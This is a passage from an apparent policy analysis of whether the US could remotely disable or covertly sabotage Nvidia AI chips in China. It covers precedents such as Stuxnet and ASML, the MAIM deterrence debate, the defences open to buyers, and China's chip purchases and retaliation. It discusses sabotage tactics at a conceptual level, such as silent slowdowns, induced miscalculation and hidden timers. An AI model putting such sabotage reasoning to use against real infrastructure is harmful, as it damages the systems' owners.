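A saboteur could also slow the chips slightly, or make them miscalculate now and then, and hope nobody noticed. Large clusters have so many faults that a few more might not stand out. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described 54 days of training on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s. Unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times, about once every three hours. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused more than half of these. Six interruptions came from silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error.

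Secretly slowing chips does less damage than shutting them down, unless the slowdown lasts a long time. If the 24% of compute in the starting case ran 5% slower for a whole year, China would lose 1.2% of that year's compute. A year-long slowdown would have to reach 25% to match the 6% lost in a three-month outage, and ordinary speed tests would reveal a slowdown that large. A saboteur could do more damage by targeting a large training cluster, where a few slow chips delay all the others.

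Chips that gave wrong answers might do more harm than chips that ran slowly. A model in training can tolerate small random errors, and large ones often cause a sudden jump in its error rate, after which engineers return to an earlier saved copy. Medium-sized errors could waste weeks or leave the model somewhat worse. Engineers can check for errors by running the same calculation on several chips. If every Nvidia chip had the same hidden fault, they would have to compare the results with those from another company's chips, which many Chinese operators now have.

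Stuxnet changed the speed of Iranian centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings, so the machines appeared to be breaking by themselves. Its creators made no demand, and couldn't have made one without telling Iran why its centrifuges were failing. Secretly sabotaging AI chips would have the same limitation. It would delay a rival only while the rival misunderstood the cause, and it couldn't be used to coerce the rival during that time.

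### Tractors, inverters and fighter jets

Sellers have remotely disabled machines before, and governments have often feared that they would. The evidence is much stronger in some cases than in others.

| Machine | Evidence of remote control | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|
| ASML chip-making machines in Taiwan | Anonymous sources describe a remote shut-off | No known use |
| John Deere farm machines stolen in Ukraine | Reports that the thieves could not start them | Yes, in 2022 |
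| Chinese solar inverters | Anonymous sources describe undocumented radios | No known use of the radios, but a separate remote shutdown in 2024 |
| F-35 fighter jets | None for a kill switch; dependence on American support is well documented | No known remote shutdown; the US cut off Turkey's supply in 2019 |

ASML is the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely shut down its machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and that the company had reassured Dutch officials about this. The report relied on people familiar with the matter, and nobody has publicly demonstrated the shut-off. It would be meant to keep an invader from using the factories. TSMC, which owns the machines, would presumably want that too, whereas disabling exported AI chips would target their Chinese owners. Publicity also makes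 the ASML threat more effective, because Beijing has to know about it to be deterred. China can't respond by isolating or modifying the machines, since it has not yet captured them.

The clearest example of a remote lock working in a war comes from Ukraine, where Russian troops took farm machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. CNN reported in May 2022 that some had travelled more than 1,100 km to Chechnya, where the thieves found them remotely locked. The dealer could also track them by GPS. The lock made the machines less valuable to the thieves but did not get them back. The thieves were reportedly looking for someone to bypass it, and they might also have sold the machines for parts.

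Solar inverters convert the current from solar panels into the kind that the grid uses. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Such a radio could provide a way around the owner's firewall, which a hidden switch in a GPU would lack. The report relied on two unnamed people, did not name the manufacturers and gave no evidence that anyone had used the devices. It also said that in November 2024 inverters in the United States and elsewhere stopped after someone disabled them from China, and that a commercial dispute followed between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. The ordinary internet connection that a supplier uses to maintain inverters can also let the supplier switch them off.

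Fear of an F-35 kill switch spread through Europe in March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The Pentagon office that runs the programme denied that a switch existed, and no evidence has contradicted that denial. But most foreign air forces that fly the jet depend on the United States for spare parts, software and the data files that help the aircraft recognise threats. Without these supplies, the jets would still fly at first but become less useful over weeks and months.

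The United States has already tried to use this dependence. It warned that it would remove Turkey from the F-35 programme if Turkey bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles. The threat was open and credible, and Turkey had paid more than $1 billion towards the jets, but it took delivery of the missiles in July 2019. The United States expelled it from the programme that month.

AI chips differ from the stolen tractors because China has had years to prepare for a shutdown, while the thieves could not inspect the tractors before taking them and had no engineers waiting to study them. Turkey's refusal is probably the better guide to how Beijing would respond to a threat, and ASML's shut-off is probably the better guide to how a publicly known lock might deter an attack.

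### Sabotage as deterrence

The best-known defence of sabotaging a rival's AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole control of a vastly superhuman AI would threaten every other state's survival. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and governments would hold back from such projects because they knew this. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

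The sabotage they describe begins with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, escalates to open attacks on power and cooling systems, and could end with missiles aimed at data centres. In a separate part of the strategy, on keeping AI chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, they propose firmware that could disable chips outside their authorised locations. MAIM therefore doesn't depend on a kill switch in chips sold to China, although someone who accepts its logic might well want one.

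Critics doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr point out in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (RAND, 2025) that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on striking first to stop a project. A state that lost its data centres this way might well treat it as an act of war. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that rivals would need clear lines showing which AI projects would provoke sabotage, set early enough to leave time to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may not be able to see how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they could miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false alarm.

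Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information, and that projects needing huge data centres and many well-known researchers are hard to hide completely. This is a reasonable answer to Arnold, but it does less to address the worry about escalation, because a government can be fairly sure of what its rival is building and still start a war by attacking the project.

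A kill switch could make a first strike less violent, since disabling a cluster kills nobody and the chips may work again later. But China has no comparable way to disable American chips remotely, so it would have to rely on cyberattacks or missiles to threaten American clusters in return. If Chinese leaders expected their Nvidia clusters to fail early in a crisis, they would have a reason to act sooner, or to move their most important project to Chinese chips beforehand.

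## How a dependent state can protect itself, and what suspicion costs the seller

Moving an important project onto Chinese chips is the most thorough protection against an American kill switch, but also the slowest and most expensive. A state that must keep using foreign chips for some years can take cheaper measures, though none protects it completely.

| Measure | What it stops | What gets past it |
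|---|---|---|
| Isolating a cluster | Commands and break-ins over the network | Timers, expiring licences, anything staff carry in |
| Freezing or vetting updates | A harmful new driver or firmware release | Functions already in the chip; old flaws |
| Testing samples | Tampering with part of a shipment | Most functions that every chip shares |
| Mixing suppliers | The loss of everything at once | The loss of one supplier's chips |
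| Holding spares | A slow decline after the seller ends support | A switch that the spares also contain |
| Renting abroad | Limits on importing chips | Pressure on the operator from other governments |
| Making chips at home | Foreign control of the design and firmware | Cuts in the supply of foreign tools and memory |

### Measures inside the data centre

A training cluster is easier to isolate than one that runs a chatbot. Training needs a large delivery of data at the start and produces a file at the end, and staff can carry both by hand. A chatbot cluster needs a network connection to receive questions, but its operator can still block all outgoing connections except a short approved list and put the management controllers on a closed network. An attacker would then have to get in through the remaining traffic.

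Isolation does not protect against an expiring licence or a hidden timer, and it gives staff the extra work of fetching each new licence.

Freezing updates also means going without security fixes, which became riskier in 2026 because AI systems can now find flaws in old software very quickly. Vetting updates before installing them everywhere is a compromise. Suppose an operator has three clusters and installs each new driver on the first immediately, on the second after two months and on the third after four. A release that stopped chips within a few weeks would disable only one cluster, but one set to act after six months would already be on all three.

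A large buyer can afford to take chips apart to look for hidden circuits. Inspecting 299 chips gives a 95% chance of catching tampering that affects 1% of a shipment. A Chinese university paid 437,350 yuan each for two H200s in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). At that price, the 299 chips would cost about 131 million yuan (almost $20 million), or 3% of the cost of a 10,000-chip order, though the microscopes and the analysis would add a great deal. A much cheaper test is to set the clocks on a few isolated servers several years ahead. This would expose a timer that relies on the server's clock, but not one that keeps time inside the chip.

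Mixing suppliers helps only if they answer to different governments. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, is American too, so China's mix has to include Chinese chips. Operators then have to move code away from CUDA and usually have to keep different suppliers' chips in separate clusters, because they rarely work well together in one training run.

Spares protect against a seller that stops supplying parts. The American supercomputing centre replaced 0.45% of its GPUs a year. At that rate, a state would need about 225 spares to keep 10,000 chips running for five years. AI training is harder on the hardware. GPU and memory faults interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training at an annual rate equal to about 9% of the chips, although many of those chips probably needed only a restart. A state with 10,000 chips therefore needs between a few hundred and a few thousand spares. A switch that counts running hours would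 not affect spares in storage, but one triggered by a date could stop them as soon as staff plugged them in.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies that rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia got computing power without importing the chips. But the rented chips run the same firmware, so a hidden switch could stop them too. Renting also makes the customer dependent on the operator, who can cut off all the rented computing power at once by closing the account. The host government can order the operator to do so, and the remote access rule lets Washington put legal pressure on the operator too. A dishonest operator could also copy the customer's models or data.

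Nvidia has added its own commercial condition that foreign cloud companies earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Renting abroad is therefore probably the least secure option in the table for a Chinese company worried about being cut off. It made sense mainly because it was the only legal way to use Nvidia's best chips.

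### China's purchases since August 2025

In August 2025 Beijing advised companies to avoid the H20. Later that month Nvidia asked some of its suppliers to pause work on the chip, according to Reuters.

In September the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had taken the firmer step of telling ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for the Chinese market to stay within the American limits, and some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The newspaper also reported that officials had concluded that Chinese chips now matched the Nvidia models China could legally buy.

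In November 2025 Reuters reported new guidance for data centres that had received any state money. New projects had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case about projects further along. Beijing doesn't seem to have published any of these instructions, so public knowledge of their exact wording and reach depends on what unnamed people told reporters.

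President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales gave Beijing a harder choice, because the H200 is much better than anything made in China. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had told shipping agents the chip was not permitted. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch. Few chips arrived. By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July *The Information* reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). This history comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story.

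The first deliveries came in August. James reported that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, two people told Reuters. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. An American official said in July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, so nearly all of these chips must have arrived later. At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters reported at the end of 2025, they would be worth about $16 billion. But Nvidia recorded only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to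 China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, enough for about 90,000 chips. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not yet counted most of these chips as sales to China.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned the week before and Washington had announced the remote access rule the previous day, so Beijing's limits are only one possible reason.

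Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a server with newer Blackwell chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

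### What Chinese chip makers can supply

Chinese chips made up 41% of the AI chips Chinese buyers received in 2025, and their share is growing. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) describes the two companies as set to dominate the country's AI server market. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to end up with 90% of that market.

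Market share is a misleading measure of self-sufficiency, because a country can raise its own chipmakers' share by keeping foreign chips out. Judged by total output, China is still far from self-sufficient. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches about the same figure on assumptions it calls very aggressive, with Huawei making 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, because Nvidia is improving its chips and selling more of them. The article argues for keeping the export controls, but Epoch AI's separate estimate makes its 2026 figure more credible.

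Huawei's own plans look smaller than the Council's assumptions. People familiar with them told Bloomberg that the company would make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, a figure that includes some already in its inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's 910C chip contains two. If Huawei used all 1.6 million dies for 910Cs, it would get 800,000 chips.

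The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has relied on stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggled HBM and slower substitutes. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet, although Huawei is selling chips with own-brand HBM and has not named the manufacturer.

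The processors are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, can process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut dies) a month in 2026. Huawei would need at most a third of that to make millions of dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* suggests less capacity. It describes a plan to raise Chinese output fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month within two years, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000. It also says that SMIC gets far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does, and that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished processor. If an American switch disabled China's Nvidia chips, replacements that Huawei started making the same day would arrive long after the crisis.

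Huawei is trying to catch up faster. In September 2026 it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to become less scarce by 2030, but thinks Huawei will still be three to four years behind. It expects the main constraint then to be the weaker performance of Huawei's chips, because Nvidia has access to more advanced factories.

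Switching to Chinese chips would end China's dependence on Nvidia's signing key, but its supply of new chips would still depend on foreign companies. The United States and its allies could delay production of Huawei's Ascend chips by cutting off memory, factory tools and the engineers who maintain those tools, but this would not stop chips already delivered from working.

### Security or industrial policy

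Fear of kill switches explains the August 2025 advice, which was strictest for government and national security work, better than it explains the later decisions. The order on the RTX Pro 6000D applied to private internet companies and came with a judgement that Chinese chips were now good enough. The speed of Huawei's chips doesn't affect whether a foreign chip has a hidden switch, so that judgement makes sense only as part of a policy to help Chinese suppliers.

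The rule on state-funded data centres is more mixed. State funding is a rough guide to which sites matter most to the government, but a data centre with a local subsidy may rent its servers to game developers. A government that feared a kill switch would also worry most about chips already doing important work, but the rule was strictest for projects that had barely started, where removing foreign chips cost least and would send the most new orders to Chinese makers.

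The limits on the H200 look mostly like industrial policy. Officials allowed it for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and steered companies to Chinese chips for inference. This division also has a security benefit, since a shutdown would delay new models but leave existing services running. But it puts the foreign chips in the projects that a rival would most want to slow down.

Some purchases suggest the opposite. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026. If this was the two-card purchase that EconoTimes describes, it is weak evidence, because two cards could just as well be for a small research project or for engineers to examine. The order for 3 million RTX Pro 5500s is stronger evidence. Those cards also run Nvidia-signed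 firmware, so a ban based on kill switches should have covered them. But the reporting doesn't show whether Beijing approved the order.

Beijing has a third motive, fear of losing future chip supplies, which is easily confused with fear of a kill switch but explains its decisions better. Reuters attributed the delays over the H200 to concern about depending on American technology. The United States has repeatedly restricted supplies since 2022, but it is not known to have disabled a chip in a Chinese data centre.

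That fear also explains the policy of keeping 600,000 H200s in storage, even though a chip that might stop one day is still more useful than no chip. If Reuters' figure is right, the stored chips equal about 30% of all the compute China had at the end of 2025. Storing them makes sense only if each Nvidia chip would take an order away from Huawei and so delay the day when China can manage without Nvidia, in which case the security argument is nearly the same as the industrial one.

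### What Nvidia has lost

China supplied about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the summons, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. The American ban on the H20 in April 2025 caused the first large losses. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of unsold chips and said it had missed another $2.5 billion in sales that quarter.

Beijing's part is easier to see later in the year. In August 2025, after the US had again allowed the sales, Kress told investors that Nvidia might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s the next quarter if political problems eased. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of its investor call. That was less than 0.1% of the $57 billion in revenue Kress reported in *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The company blamed both politics and stronger Chinese competition for the missing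 orders, so suspicion of a kill switch accounts for only some of the gap.

Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. He argued for years that leaving it to Chinese companies would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). As a seller, he had reason to estimate high, and his figure assumes no restrictions from either side. Still, three customers alone were ready to spend $35 billion on RTX Pro cards, a weaker product, which suggests that his estimate isn't absurd.

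Nvidia has easily survived the loss of Chinese sales because buyers elsewhere took almost everything it could make, so the risk of losing China is not, by itself, a strong reason for the company to refuse to build a kill switch.

### Buyers in other countries

Other governments have also had reasons to worry about American suppliers. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court itself. That July the company suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner sanctioned by the European Union, and restored them after Nayara went to court. The two cases showed officials in Europe and India how fast an outside supplier can act, although closing a software account is far easier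 than disabling a chip.

Such worries have increased demand for sovereign compute, meaning data centres that a country controls and can keep running without another government's permission. So far this has brought Nvidia more business. Kress said in August 2025 that the company expected more than $20 billion that financial year from sovereign AI projects. A government that builds such a data centre controls the building, the data and the staff, but Nvidia still signs the firmware for any Nvidia chips it uses.

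These buyers have few alternatives. Huawei offered small numbers of its chips in the Middle East and South-East Asia in 2025, but it can't meet demand in China. A Saudi buyer who distrusted the American government would have to decide whether to trust the Chinese government, since Huawei controls the firmware on its chips much as Nvidia controls the firmware on its own. American sellers will probably lose few sales to suspicion in third countries until another supplier has plenty of chips to sell.

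The remote access rule gave Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil a new grievance by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to them. Supporters of location checks reply that a reliable check would let Washington approve such sales with less fear of diversion. This argument is reasonable for an honest operator in Malaysia, which gives up little by running a tool that reports where its chips are and can't change how they work. A supplier to that market has said it would accept the tool in exchange for faster approvals.

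But Washington has promised nothing in return, and the rule favours American-owned companies. A Malaysian-owned operator could therefore accept every check and still wait longer for chips than a nearby American competitor. That risk gives the Malaysian government a better reason to want independence than rumours about kill switches do.

### Rare earths and retaliation

China can also withhold goods the United States needs. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and the machines that make chips. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, Beijing required export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for several days.

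In October 2025 Beijing announced much wider controls that would have required foreign companies to get Chinese permission to export products containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. Officials would have reviewed uses in the most advanced chips case by case. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its own restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The April licences stayed in place. Stanciuc reports that the broader trade truce is due to end in January 2027.

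China has kept retaliating in smaller ways. In August 2026 it responded to American restrictions on Chinese companies with tighter export controls on drone parts, penalties against American testing firms and a national security investigation of imported printers and copiers. Its commerce ministry described these measures as restrained, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). Beijing openly presented the printer investigation as part of its retaliation in a trade dispute. This matters for interpreting the H20 affair, because it shows that opening a security inquiry into foreign equipment is not proof that officials have found something wrong with it.

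On 17 November 2026 the commerce ministry issued another warning, this time over the remote access rule. It said that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but it named none and called for talks in the same statement, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and objected to American interference in China's trade with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China was probably vague about the countermeasures on purpose, because Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen.

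### Whether mutual dependence deters the use of a switch

The truce of October 2025 is the best evidence that mutual dependence restrains both governments. Each had found something that the other could not quickly replace, and each suspended its newest controls. If Washington openly disabled Chinese data centres during a trade dispute, Beijing could stop magnet exports the next day, and American factories would suffer for months. An American president would need a very strong reason to accept that damage in return for depriving China of a few weeks of computing.

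This restraint depends on Beijing knowing who was responsible. Sabotage that looked like ordinary faults might bring no retaliation, but Chinese engineers could work out the cause a year later, and China could retaliate then.

Mutual dependence would do much less to deter Washington from using a hidden switch in a war over Taiwan, the situation to which such a switch is best suited. Both governments would probably have stopped most trade already, so China could no longer threaten to cut off rare earths. Washington would also have less reason to protect Nvidia's reputation.

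The balance is also changing as each side reduces its dependence on the other. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and to support a new magnet factory. China is replacing Nvidia's chips. These efforts make each country harder to hurt, but they also leave the other with less to lose from a complete break. If Chinese companies stopped buying from Nvidia, Washington would have no Nvidia sales in China to protect, while the Nvidia chips already running there would remain exposed to any kill switch until their owners replaced them.
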